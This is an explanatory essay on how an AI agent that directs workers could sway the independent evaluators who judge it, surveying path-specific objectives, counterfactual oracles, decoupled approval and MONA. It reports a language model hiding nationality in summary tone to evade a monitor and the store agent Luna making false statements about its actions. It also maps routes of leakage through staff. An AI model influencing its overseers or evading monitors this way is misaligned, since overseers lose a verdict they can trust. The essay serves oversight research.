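# Indirect influence on independent evaluators through the workers an AI agent directs

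## What does it mean to bar an AI agent from its evaluators, and why do it?

A contact bar is a rule that forbids an AI agent to communicate with the people who judge it. The rule is awkward for an agent that manages staff, which has to talk to people all day. Designers who want the bar therefore divide the humans around the agent into two groups: workers, who take direction from it, and evaluators, who take no direction from it and judge the agent or its work, for example to decide whether to widen its authority. Workers and evaluators often know each other, so the agent may still influence evaluators indirectly by changing workers' opinions.

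A verdict is worth having only as far as it depends on the thing judged. Suppose a company's owners will let an agent spend money on its own once its evaluators find its work sound. If the agent has spent three months persuading the evaluators that its work is sound, their yes reflects the work and the persuasion together, and the owners have no way to tell how much of each. The agent need not lie to bring this about. It can choose, from the true things it might tell them, whichever they will find most reassuring. This is why some designers want an influence-limited agent, meaning an agent that chooses its actions without counting their effect on its evaluators' views as a gain. (There are several formal ways to take that aim out of an agent, and they differ in what they leave behind.)

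### The case for an independent audit

Kumar (DeepMind) and Garrabrant (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) made a more general version of this argument, not limited to persuasion, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean any part of an AI system that represents human preferences or imitates human thinking, such as a component that predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome. They distinguish what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to find out. Approval belongs with the procedures, so it is a proxy for what people want, and when a system optimizes hard enough for a proxy, the proxy tends to stop matching what it stood for (Goodhart's law).

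Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a city that asks a very capable AI system to design its mass transit. The planners are not sure that the system is safe, so they run it in a sandbox on invented city data, then on stranger invented data to see whether it still performs well. The designs look good and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the city should build depends a great deal on whether the system had a human model. Without one, the system had only the transit problem to work on, so a design that looks good is probably good. With one, it had two targets, good transit and human approval. Where these differ, the audit will miss the difference, because the audit itself consists of people approving or disapproving. They put this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. A human model raises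 the mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgement, and to that extent the auditors are no longer an independent check.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of a system's designs are sound, and that auditors pass 95% of the sound designs and 10% of the unsound ones. A pass then raises the probability that a design is sound from 80% to 97% (0.76 out of 0.78). If the system knows the auditors' blind spots so well that 90% of its unsound designs get through, a pass raises the probability only to 81% (0.76 out of 0.94), so the owners learn little from it even though the auditors have worked just as hard.

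Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that leaving out the human model does not remove the problem entirely. When auditors reject a flawed design, developers debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the auditors happen to miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and think it is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models approval directly, which acts far more often. The same outer-loop pressure would apply to a management agent. If a company replaces its agent after every bad verdict until one passes, it selects for agents that evaluators like, whatever the agents themselves were aiming for.

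Critics of the post agreed that making audits less independent is a loss, but doubted that it is a large one. They argued that designing the system well matters far more. The invented numbers partly support this. If the share of sound designs rises from 80% to 99%, a system that passes still has a 99% chance of being sound even when the auditors are thoroughly fooled, which is higher than the chance after an honest audit of the worse system. The critics also noted that such an audit checks whether outputs fit what people want. Any system that passes for the right reasons must already hold some information about people, so complete independence was never possible.

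The arithmetic in the first objection is correct, but nobody knows whether the figure for a new agent is 99%. Owners appoint evaluators to estimate that figure, and would not need them if they already knew it. The objection about information seems harder to answer, and it applies most strongly to agents that manage people. A system that designs transistors may gain very little from predicting humans, but one that does marketing gains a lot, and management is surely closer to marketing.

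### Why a manager needs two kinds of people

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use. The problem is worse for a system that manages people, because giving directions is influence. An instruction works by changing what its reader believes and intends to do. An agent that tells an engineer to fix a payroll fault before a login fault needs her to believe that payroll is more urgent. If the agent is forbidden to count its effect on anybody's views, it has no reason to prefer a clear instruction to a muddled one, since clarity helps only by affecting what she thinks. The agent also needs a decent model of her, including what she already knows and how much work she can take on.

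An AI agent barred from influencing anyone could not manage its workers, but if it could influence everyone, its evaluators' verdict would no longer be independent. The proposed solution is to restrict only its influence on the evaluators, so it may still inform, persuade and correct its workers. Two separate safeguards protect the evaluators. An influence-limited design removes the agent's reason to influence them, and the contact bar removes the direct means. With the bar alone, an ordinary agent would still gain by coaching its workers on what to tell the evaluators.

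Kumar and Garrabrant do not propose this split, and their 2019 argument supports it only in part. They argue that a system with accurate models of people is already close to one that manipulates them, so they want systems that know little about humans at all. The split loses that protection, because an agent that learns how to influence engineers also learns how to influence evaluators, who are people too and quite possibly engineers themselves. Their argument still shows the value of a judgement that the judged system did not influence, but under the split we can no longer hope that the system would not know how to interfere with it.

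For example, an agent might direct twelve engineers who build scheduling software for hospitals, setting their tasks, answering their questions and reviewing their code. Each quarter, three evaluators decide whether to widen the agent's authority, perhaps by letting it send updates to hospitals without a human sign-off. The agent is barred from contacting the evaluators, so it cannot message them, meet them or address a report to them. They base their decision on the software, its fault records, and what the engineers write and say. The bar also limits the evaluators, because they cannot ask the agent why it did what it did.

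### Leakage and legitimate information

The three evaluators need to hear from the engineers. Suppose one engineer tells them that the software double-books nurses whose shifts run past midnight, and that the agent knew this and told the team to ship anyway. Her report should change the verdict, and a scheme that kept it from the evaluators would be worse than no scheme. Suppose a colleague, pleased by some generous feedback, tells them that the agent is brilliant and that the next release will be superb. His praise should not affect the verdict, because he has not tested the release and is repeating the agent's description of it.

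Leakage is a change in the evaluators' views that the agent causes through the workers it directs and that the facts being judged do not warrant. An agent can cause leakage without intending to, and the change can hurt the agent as well as help it. For example, leakage occurs when an engineer who resents a fair correction disparages the agent to an evaluator.

An engineer's enthusiasm is harder to classify because it can be evidence, depending on what the evaluators are judging. The contentment of twelve engineers is relevant to how well the agent manages people, but much less relevant to whether the software is safe to release. One rough test is to ask how much an engineer's opinion of the software would change if the agent had treated her differently but produced work of the same quality. The more it would change, the less it is based on the software.

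Leakage can also occur when everything the workers say is true. Suppose the agent assigns the successful parts of the product to the engineers who speak to the evaluators most often, simply because they are the most experienced. Each engineer reports accurately on their own work, but the evaluators form a better impression of the whole product than it deserves. Evaluators therefore cannot rule out leakage just by checking each statement they hear, and must also ask what they have not been told.

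The agent's effect on its workers can reach the evaluators by four routes. In conversation, an engineer passes on opinions of the agent that she got, at least partly, from the agent. In shared documents, such as design notes and fault reports, engineers repeat the agent's own descriptions of the work, which they took from its instructions. Evaluators also pick up the agent's general reputation in the company, which they can't trace to a particular remark and check. Finally, workplace norms affect what evaluators regard as ordinary. If twelve engineers accept the agent's decisions without a second look, an evaluator who wants one starts to seem fussy. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company being judged, encounters all four daily.

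### An agent that already directs workers: Andon Market

The full arrangement, with its contact bar and separate evaluators, remains a proposal, but AI agents already direct workers. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in spring 2026 under the management of Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. Luna is not an influence-limited agent, and no contact bar separates it from the people who oversee it. The shop shows what an agent can decide about people, and what review looks like when nobody has split the roles.

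Andon Labs, the startup behind the experiment, took the premises on a three-year lease and asked Luna to set up a profitable shop there. Luna had a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and a connection to the internet. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna held about twenty job interviews by video call, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that it hired two full-time workers.

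Luna's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own voice, adds that Luna approved stock orders and changes to employees' schedules without prior human approval, and referred a broken checkout tool to "the Board". There is some reason for caution about this self-report. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, records false statements by Luna about its own actions, though the entry's summary is itself AI-generated.

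Andon Labs employs every worker and guarantees their pay. According to News Anyway, a monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then step in. But in a launch statement quoted by blooloop, the company predicts that as such experiments continue "humans will not be able to stay in the loop".

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to part ways with an employee who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that a staff handbook Luna had written earlier allowed a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within thirty days, and reduced hours or dismissal for further lateness. Luna then lost track of the handbook, and the lateness went on for months. When the lab eventually told Luna to search its memory, Luna found the rules and proposed a documented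 verbal warning, because no formal step was on file.

The lab's role in the dismissal matters more for the question of independence. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), relaying TIME magazine's account of the shop's logs, reports that a member of the lab's staff told Luna that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place offline, and asked it to consider whether this was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after that. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, conceded that the question was leading. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said the standard for overruling Luna was whether a decision was illegal or unethical, and he judged this one to be neither.

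So the lab reviewed a recommendation that its own employee had steered. The influence visible in the logs runs from overseer to agent, the reverse of what a contact bar guards against, but it weakens the review in much the same way, because the lab's approval adds little to what its employee already thought. The published accounts also disagree about whether Luna had warned the worker. According to Stan, Luna issued progressive warnings for months; according to Mint, it at first excused each late arrival and issued none. The discrepancy matters because Luna's recommendation depended on whether earlier warnings had failed. An evaluator who had taken no part in managing the shop could have asked the worker about the warnings.

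Luna can also write to its overseers about its staff. When an employee messaged that they were leaving in the middle of a shift, Luna told them to turn around and come back. Mint reports that Luna then logged the episode in a note that opens with "Incident, Board" and calls it a significant performance issue. The note may well have been fair, but in the hospital software company the engineers are the evaluators' main witnesses, and an agent that could write to the evaluators could lower an engineer's standing before the engineer had said anything. The contact bar would prevent this, but it would not stop the engineers from talking about one another or repeating what the agent had told them about a colleague.

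## Does an agent that does not aim to influence its evaluators still influence them?

An agent can change its evaluators' views without aiming to, and banning contact between them does little to prevent this when the influence passes through workers. Planned influence occurs when the agent chooses an act because it expects the act to change what evaluators think. Trained influence can occur without that expectation. If developers adjust the agent after each verdict to make whatever preceded a good verdict more likely, habits that happen to please evaluators grow stronger, even if the agent doesn't know who its evaluators are. Accidental influence is a side effect that neither the agent nor its training selected.

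In the hospital software company, a single habit could have any of these origins. Suppose the agent opens each code review with praise, and the engineers enjoy working for it and speak warmly of it to the evaluators at lunch. The evaluators hear the same thing whatever led the agent to give praise. The agent may have worked out that happy engineers make evaluators more lenient. Or it may have praised people haphazardly at first, and developers then reinforced the habit after good quarters. Or it may give praise because that gets faults fixed faster, and the engineers' warm words are a by-product.

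The contact bar stops direct messages to the evaluators, whatever their cause, but does not stop the praise. An influence-limited design, if it works, goes further and removes planned influence, but it leaves accidental influence in place. Whether it also removes trained influence depends on what the developers feed back into training.

### Scoring actions as if the evaluators' view could not move

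Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give the most explicit method for removing an agent's aim to influence part of its environment, in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their example is a person's political beliefs. An evaluator's opinion of the agent also fits, since nobody can say in advance how high it should be.

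The method starts from a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the agent's action, another is the score the agent maximizes, and the rest describe the world. The agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from the action, through that thing, to the score. The designer therefore breaks every such chain in the calculation of the score, while leaving the world as it is:

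1. Mark the delicate variable, Z.
2. Choose a default action, d, that the agent might harmlessly have taken instead.
3. Estimate the value that Z would have had after the default action, Z(d).
4. Score each candidate action, a, by letting everything else respond to a while Z stays at Z(d).

An ordinary agent maximizes U(a, Z(a)), where U is the score. An agent with a path-specific objective maximizes U(a, Z(d)), so it gains nothing by changing Z.

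Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no points but clears the path. An ordinary agent does this and then takes the short path for 10 points. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate and fixes it at "on the path", the short path scores 0 whether or not the agent pushes the person first. The agent therefore takes the long path, even without an explicit rule against pushing people.

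Farquhar, Carey and Everitt then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barged the person into the river by accident. Once the person was in the river, the agent deliberately took the short path and collected its 10 points. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. It is more worrying when the delicate variable is somebody's judgement.

### The same diagram with workers in it

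In the hospital software company, the delicate variable is the evaluators' view of the agent. The engineers' beliefs cannot also be delicate, because the agent has to change them to manage the engineers. One arrow runs directly from the agent to the evaluators' view, and the ban on contact blocks it. A longer chain runs from the agent through the engineers to that view. The evaluators' view affects the agent's score if, for example, the agent earns points for updates sent to hospitals and could send more with wider authority.

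Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is choosing how the engineers spend a week. Fixing the fault that double-books nurses is worth 3 points, and rehearsing a polished demonstration for colleagues is worth 1 point. Getting wider authority is worth another 10 points. The evaluators have a 50% chance of granting it after an ordinary week. The repair does not change that chance, because the evaluators will not hear about it before they decide. The demonstration raises the chance to 80%, because the engineers come away excited and talk about it.

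| Arrows left out of the score | Repair | Demonstration | Agent chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 + 5 = 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 | Demonstration |
| Agent to evaluators | 3 + 5 = 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 | Demonstration |
| Agent to evaluators, and engineers to evaluators | 3 + 5 = 8 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Repair |

Cutting only the direct arrow changes nothing, because the contact bar already blocks any influence along it. The agent still earns points for exciting the engineers. In their general diagram, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt remove the arrows into the delicate variable from the rest of the world as well as the one from the agent's action. A designer who relies on the contact bar instead of removing these arrows leaves the incentive intact.

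Holding the evaluators' view fixed removes the incentive, but the effect can remain. Suppose the agent can assign the repair by a written ticket, worth 3 points, or by encouraging each engineer in person, worth 3.2 because the work goes faster. The encouragement also happens to raise the chance of wider authority from 50% to 70%. With the view fixed, encouragement scores 8.2 and the ticket 8, so the agent encourages people, and the evaluators really do become more favourable. (How large such shifts are among real people is a separate question.)

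Penalizing the agent for any change in the evaluators' view would give it a reason to silence the engineer who wants to report the double-booking. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt distinguish their method, path-specific objectives, from attempts to keep a variable constant. An agent with a path-specific objective gains nothing from the evaluators' ignorance or from their justified approval, so its reason to do good work has to come from some other part of the score.

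Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found accidental influence in their experiments. They simulated a system that recommends articles to users who, by assumption, grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even a system that recommended topics at random caused some drift. The researchers call a delicate variable "stable" if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and they say their method gives safety only when the variable is stable.

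They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable because people can think for themselves and are influenced in many directions. Evaluators who depend on twelve engineers, all directed by the same agent, have much less of that protection.

The fallible ice cream agent shows how accidental influence can grow, because its calculation starts from the person's current state. Likewise, if the evaluators have already become too trusting, the agent can take their trust as given and schedule a release that more careful evaluators would have stopped. The designer could fix the evaluators' view in the calculation at its first-quarter value, but the agent would then plan around opinions they no longer hold.

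### What the designer has to know

The calculation protects only against paths that the designer has drawn. If the diagram omits the engineers' lunches with the evaluators, the score may still reward the agent for what happens there. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt list finding the right diagram as an open difficulty, along with observing psychological states such as beliefs. Both are severe in an office, where people who are not on the organization chart may carry opinions between engineers and evaluators.

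The designer must also decide what an "uninfluenced" evaluator would think. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt offer several baselines: the evaluators' present view, a rule for how such views usually change, or the view they would have formed if a trusted policy had been choosing the actions. In the software company, the trusted policy might be that of a competent human manager. But a human manager also affects what engineers tell evaluators, so choosing this baseline means deciding how much influence is normal.

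The choice of probability can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent can either prepare for direct hospital updates, which is worth 10 points if the evaluators widen its authority and nothing otherwise, or do other work that is worth 4 points for certain. If the baseline chance that the evaluators widen its authority is 50%, preparation scores 5 and the agent prepares. If the agent instead uses the designer's estimate that an uninfluenced evaluator would agree only 30% of the time, preparation scores 3 and the agent does the other work.

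The baseline must not depend on anything the agent's action has affected. If the designer estimates it by polling evaluators after the engineers have spoken to them, the score again includes the agent's influence through the engineers. When effects unfold over several time steps, an experiment generally can't measure the score, because it combines engineers who respond to what the agent did with evaluators who respond to an action it did not take, and the two never occur together. A simulator could compute the score, but one good enough to predict the evaluators is the kind of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep away from the judged system.

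Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, had earlier given much the same construction for "banned" routes of influence. He adds the condition that any state of the banned route that could follow the default action must also be possible after every other action. For example, if the default is to release no software, the evaluators' default state might be "has seen no release". That state is impossible after an action that shows them the release, so the score for that action is undefined.

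### Counterfactual oracles

Other designs change the feedback that the agent receives. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that an oracle rewarded for accuracy would choose answers that change the world to its advantage. They proposed hiding its answer from everyone on a small, random share of occasions, which they call erasures. An automatic system then waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. Its best answer is therefore its honest forecast of a world in which nobody reads that answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as two linked worlds, one real and one counterfactual, with no arrow from the real world to the reward.

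Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 when the network's prediction of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it was predicting what each company would have earned if the prediction had not been published. The experiment shows that the intended separation worked and that it made published predictions less accurate, but the setup guaranteed that erasure was perfect.

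In a workplace, an erasure has to hide the answer from workers too. If an engineer sees it and repeats it to the person who determines the outcome, the reward again depends on what the oracle wrote. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn that after an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate the second's answer and its effects. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think people would ask again, perhaps in different words, because they still want to know. They also describe two companies whose oracles each ignore their own published forecast of semiconductor prices but take account of the other's. The two oracles can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast that neither would have reached alone. Workers who repeat an agent's earlier opinions could undo an erasure in a similar way.

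The proposal has a more basic problem when the agent is a manager, because engineers cannot follow instructions that have been erased. The company could hide some of the agent's forecasts, but if it hid a week's instructions from the engineers, it would have no work done under those instructions to judge. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures occur only in the model the system uses for planning. A management agent of this type could issue real instructions while planning as if they never affected the evaluators. Someone would have to specify that imaginary world, which again requires a diagram and a baseline.

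### Consequence-blind prediction

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores any connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. They point out that asking an oracle about a counterfactual world does not guarantee that it is consequence-blind. A person asked whether Superman would beat Harry Potter knows the fight is imaginary but may still choose an answer to impress friends.

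An agent scored on the accuracy of its forecasts can have an incentive to influence its evaluators, so ordinary accuracy scores do not produce consequence-blindness. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that scoring rules which reward honest forecasts of a fixed world can reward manipulation when forecasts change the outcome. Suppose an agent has to forecast whether its evaluators will approve a release, and the engineers pass the forecast on to them. If it says 50%, the chance of approval stays at 50%. If it says 95%, the optimism spreads and the chance becomes 95%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected squared error is 0.25 for the first and about 0.05 for the second, so the agent scores better by making its evaluators more predictable. The paper also constructs scoring rules that remove this incentive within its model.

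Rubi and Johannes concluded that nobody knew how to train an oracle to ignore all the effects of its predictions. Work on Scientist AI, a proposed design built around a predictor with no goals, has since tried to do this by restricting training. As *AI Safety* (2026) describes it, the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but its training does not reward it for causing the change. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument for this "consequence-invariant" training. It rules out even choosing between saved versions of the predictor by comparing the errors they made after deployment, because that would favour versions whose predictions had made the world easier to predict.

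Workers' conversations do not by themselves break this separation, because nothing that happens after deployment counts in the predictor's favour. The owners can still reintroduce the outer-loop pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant describe by keeping whichever version gets the best verdict. The resulting influence is trained, even if every training run followed the rules.

Later training data pose a subtler problem. Scientist AI's designers want to record each statement with its source, so that the predictor learns "an engineer said the release is superb" and not "the release is superb". But if the engineer was repeating the predictor's own forecast, the recorded source is wrong. Scientist AI also only makes predictions, so it would be just one part of a management system. In the proposed design, it estimates the risks of an action, and another component decides whether to permit it.

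### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied how to train an agent that can tamper with all of its feedback. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their agent picks two actions independently, using the same rule for choosing both. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. If the action it carries out inflates the supervisor's ratings, the inflated rating goes to the other action, which was chosen independently, so the inflation does not favour tampering.

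The experiment testing this idea used a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The room stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes. Two algorithms that used approval without decoupling tampered in 26% and 18%, and with decoupling these figures fell to 12% and 6%. A comparison agent, whose feedback did not pass through the blocks, also disturbed them in 6% of episodes. That agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% directly measures accidental influence in this room. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not include a human supervisor who could be won over.

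The guarantee assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. Suppose evaluators would honestly rate a pep talk at 3 and a code review at 5. If happy engineers make the evaluators more generous, and every rating rises by 4 points, the ratings become 7 and 9, and the code review still rates higher. But engineers who enjoyed a pep talk are likely to praise pep talks in particular. Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises its own ratings, and they acknowledge that such actions violate their assumption.

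If the extra 4 points go only to pep talks, and only on days when the agent has given one, the average rating of a pep talk is 3 + 4q, where q is the share of days with pep talks. This exceeds the average rating of code review once q is above one half. Below that, training still favours code review, which fits Uesato and colleagues' suspicion that decoupling may work as long as self-aggrandizing actions are rare. But engineers remember pep talks, and if the effect of one lasts a month, one a month is enough to keep the evaluators' ratings inflated. Decoupling is therefore a weak protection against opinions that workers hold for a long time.

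### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), keep an action's later effects out of the agent's training feedback by limiting how far back training assigns credit. Suppose the agent hands out easy tasks in March, and the contented engineers persuade the evaluators to give it a better rating in April. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the easy tasks with the April rating. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

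In one experiment, a language model summarized loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write more favourable or more doubtful summaries depending on nationality, and a monitor that checked the summaries for mentions of nationality almost never flagged them. The model did not learn to do this under MONA.

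The researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward in one case, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information in its tone. They think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. A covert signal can therefore come from an existing tendency, without any plan to evade anyone.

A further experiment comes close to the problem of workers. Instead of using forecasts, the researchers passed each summary to a second, fixed model, which made the loan decision, and then based their approval of the summary on how the decision turned out. The summarizing model again learned to encode nationality in its tone. The fixed model had no stake in the outcome and was only responding to what it read, as an engineer responds to an encouraging instruction. Engineers have the same role as the fixed model if evaluators wait to see how they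 take an instruction before rating it. An office gives slower and noisier feedback than this two-step task, so the habit would probably take much longer to form there, but the incentive is the same.

MONA therefore protects against influence through workers only if the approver rates an instruction before anyone acts on it. Step length matters for the same reason, because a step that lasts a quarter would include the instruction, the lunches and the rating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that even with short steps, the agent keeps an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making a plan look better than it is.

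In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approver with a learned and therefore imperfect one. The experiment used a small grid world in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. Data released with the original work showed this cheating in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and none under MONA. With Heath's best learned approver, the agent did not cheat either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with the ideal approver. He trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the failure to too little training. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn how to cheat at it, so the result is weak evidence that imperfect approvers are safe.

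MONA is also hard to reconcile with the bar on contact between the agent and its evaluators. An approver has to read each of the agent's instructions and forecast its value. If the evaluators are the approvers, the agent is in effect writing to them every day. The company could appoint separate approvers and keep the evaluators for the quarterly verdict, but the approvers would also have opinions of the agent, and the evaluators might well ask them what they think.

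## How much influence can pass through workers?

If the engineers are the only link between the agent and the evaluators, the evaluators' views can reflect no more of what the agent said than the engineers took in and passed on. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this exact. Write A for what the agent tells the engineers, K for what they retain of it, M for what they pass on, and V for the evaluators' resulting views. As long as each of these depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it,

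I(A; V) ≤ I(A; M) ≤ I(A; K),

where I(A; V) is the mutual information between A and V. Its unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

Suppose the agent gives each release one of sixteen equally likely ratings, so each rating carries four bits. If the engineers remember only whether the rating was in the upper or lower half, they retain one bit, and the evaluators cannot recover the other three by questioning them. If the engineers also report the wrong half one time in ten, the evaluators receive about 0.53 bits. If the evaluators then mishear the engineers one time in ten, they receive about 0.32 bits.

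The condition that M be the only link between the agent and the evaluators is hard to meet. Both may read the same fault reports, in which case the agent's remarks and the evaluators' views will agree to some extent even if no engineer carried anything between them. To apply the inequality here, one has to hold the contents of those reports fixed and ask how much agreement remains. M must also include the software, because engineers write it on the agent's instructions and evaluators test it. The evaluators ought to have this information, but the inequality does not distinguish it from leakage.

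### A verdict is only one bit

The bound is not reassuring, because influencing a verdict doesn't take much information. A decision to approve or reject carries at most one bit. Twelve engineers who each passed on one bit a day would pass on 720 bits in a quarter of sixty working days.

An agent needs far less than one bit of information to influence a verdict. Suppose the agent is equally likely to brief the engineers warmly or flatly, and the evaluators approve 60% of the time after a warm briefing and 50% after a flat one. The mutual information between briefing and verdict is only about 0.007 bits, but the warm briefing raises the chance of approval by a fifth. When evaluators are close to their threshold, even a very small influence can change the verdict.

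The bound also leaves out the effect of a constant briefing. If the agent always briefs the engineers warmly, A never varies, so the mutual information is zero even though the evaluators approve 60% of the time instead of 50%. Mutual information measures how well someone could guess the agent's choice of briefing from the verdict, but the owners care about how the verdict differs from the one that would have followed a different briefing. To estimate that difference, we need some account of how people change their minds.

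### A simple model of the evaluators' opinion

In DeGroot's 1974 model, people in a group repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of their own and those they hear. If one member speaks to everybody and listens to nobody, everyone else eventually adopts that member's opinion, even if it is wrong. An agent that briefs all its engineers and never revises its account of the software would be such a member. Friedkin and Johnsen later added a permanent pull towards each person's starting view, which keeps the group's influence from overriding it completely. For evaluators, the natural starting view is what their own tests show.

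A small model in this tradition has one equation:

v(t+1) = v(t) + b·(w − v(t)) + g·(s − v(t))

- v(t) is the evaluators' view in month t, expressed as the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent's next release is sound.
- w is the engineers' view on the same scale.
- s is the probability that the evaluators would assign on the strength of their own tests alone.
- b is the fraction of the distance to w that the engineers' talk moves the evaluators each month.
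- g is the fraction of the distance to s that the tests move them each month.

The evaluators' view stops moving when the two pulls cancel, at (b·w + g·s)/(b + g). Suppose the engineers are enthusiastic (w = 0.9) and the tests are inconclusive (s = 0.5). If b and g are both 0.1, the view settles at 0.70. If b falls to 0.02, it settles at 0.57. For example, if each conversation with an engineer moves an evaluator 1% of the way towards the engineers' view, ten conversations a month give a b of about 0.1, and two give about 0.02.

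These are invented numbers, and so are the others in the table, which assumes that the evaluators start at 0.5.

| b (talk) | g (tests) | View after 3 months | After 12 months | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

Only the ratio of b to g affects where the view ends up, so making the tests five times stronger has the same long-run effect as making the talk five times weaker. Either change reduces the eventual shift less than proportionally, so cutting b by four fifths reduces it by only two thirds, from 0.20 to 0.07.

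I think the last row would be the most important if its numbers were real. In it, evaluators who have no test for a question drift all the way to the engineers' view, and reducing contact only slows the drift. This is one reason the length of an evaluator's term matters. An evaluator can test whether the software double-books nurses, but it is much harder to test whether the agent would behave sensibly in a situation that has never come up.

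Suppose the evaluators widen the agent's authority once their view passes 0.6. In the first row they do so in the fourth month, and in the second and third they never do. The difference between 0.57 and 0.70 therefore determines whether they widen the agent's authority, even though it might look modest on a questionnaire.

### What the model leaves out

The model combines everything the engineers believe into a single influence on the evaluators, but some of what they believe is sound evidence. Suppose the engineers' view would have been 0.6 instead of 0.9 if the agent had done equally good work but treated them differently. With b and g at 0.1, the evaluators would then have settled at 0.55 instead of 0.70. The leakage is that difference of 0.15, not the full 0.20 by which the evaluators' view departs from the tests.

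The model also treats w and s as fixed. In practice, engineers learn from faults and may lose enthusiasm when the evaluators' tests go badly. The agent may also affect s, such as by having engineers repair whatever the evaluators are known to test. The three evaluators talk to one another, and one may distrust widespread praise and move away from it, which the model cannot represent because b is fixed and positive. Nobody appears to have measured b or g for the evaluators of an AI agent, so the model is useful for comparing arrangements but not for forecasting a verdict.

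Its most serious omission is probably an explanation of b. Twelve engineers might persuade an evaluator far more than one does, or hardly more, and which is reasonable depends on where the engineers got their opinions.

### One briefing, twelve witnesses

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who fail to account for repetition in what they hear, a failure known as persuasion bias. In the model, people gain influence by being well connected as well as by being accurate, because a well-connected person's opinion reaches others by several paths, and those others count it as new information each time.

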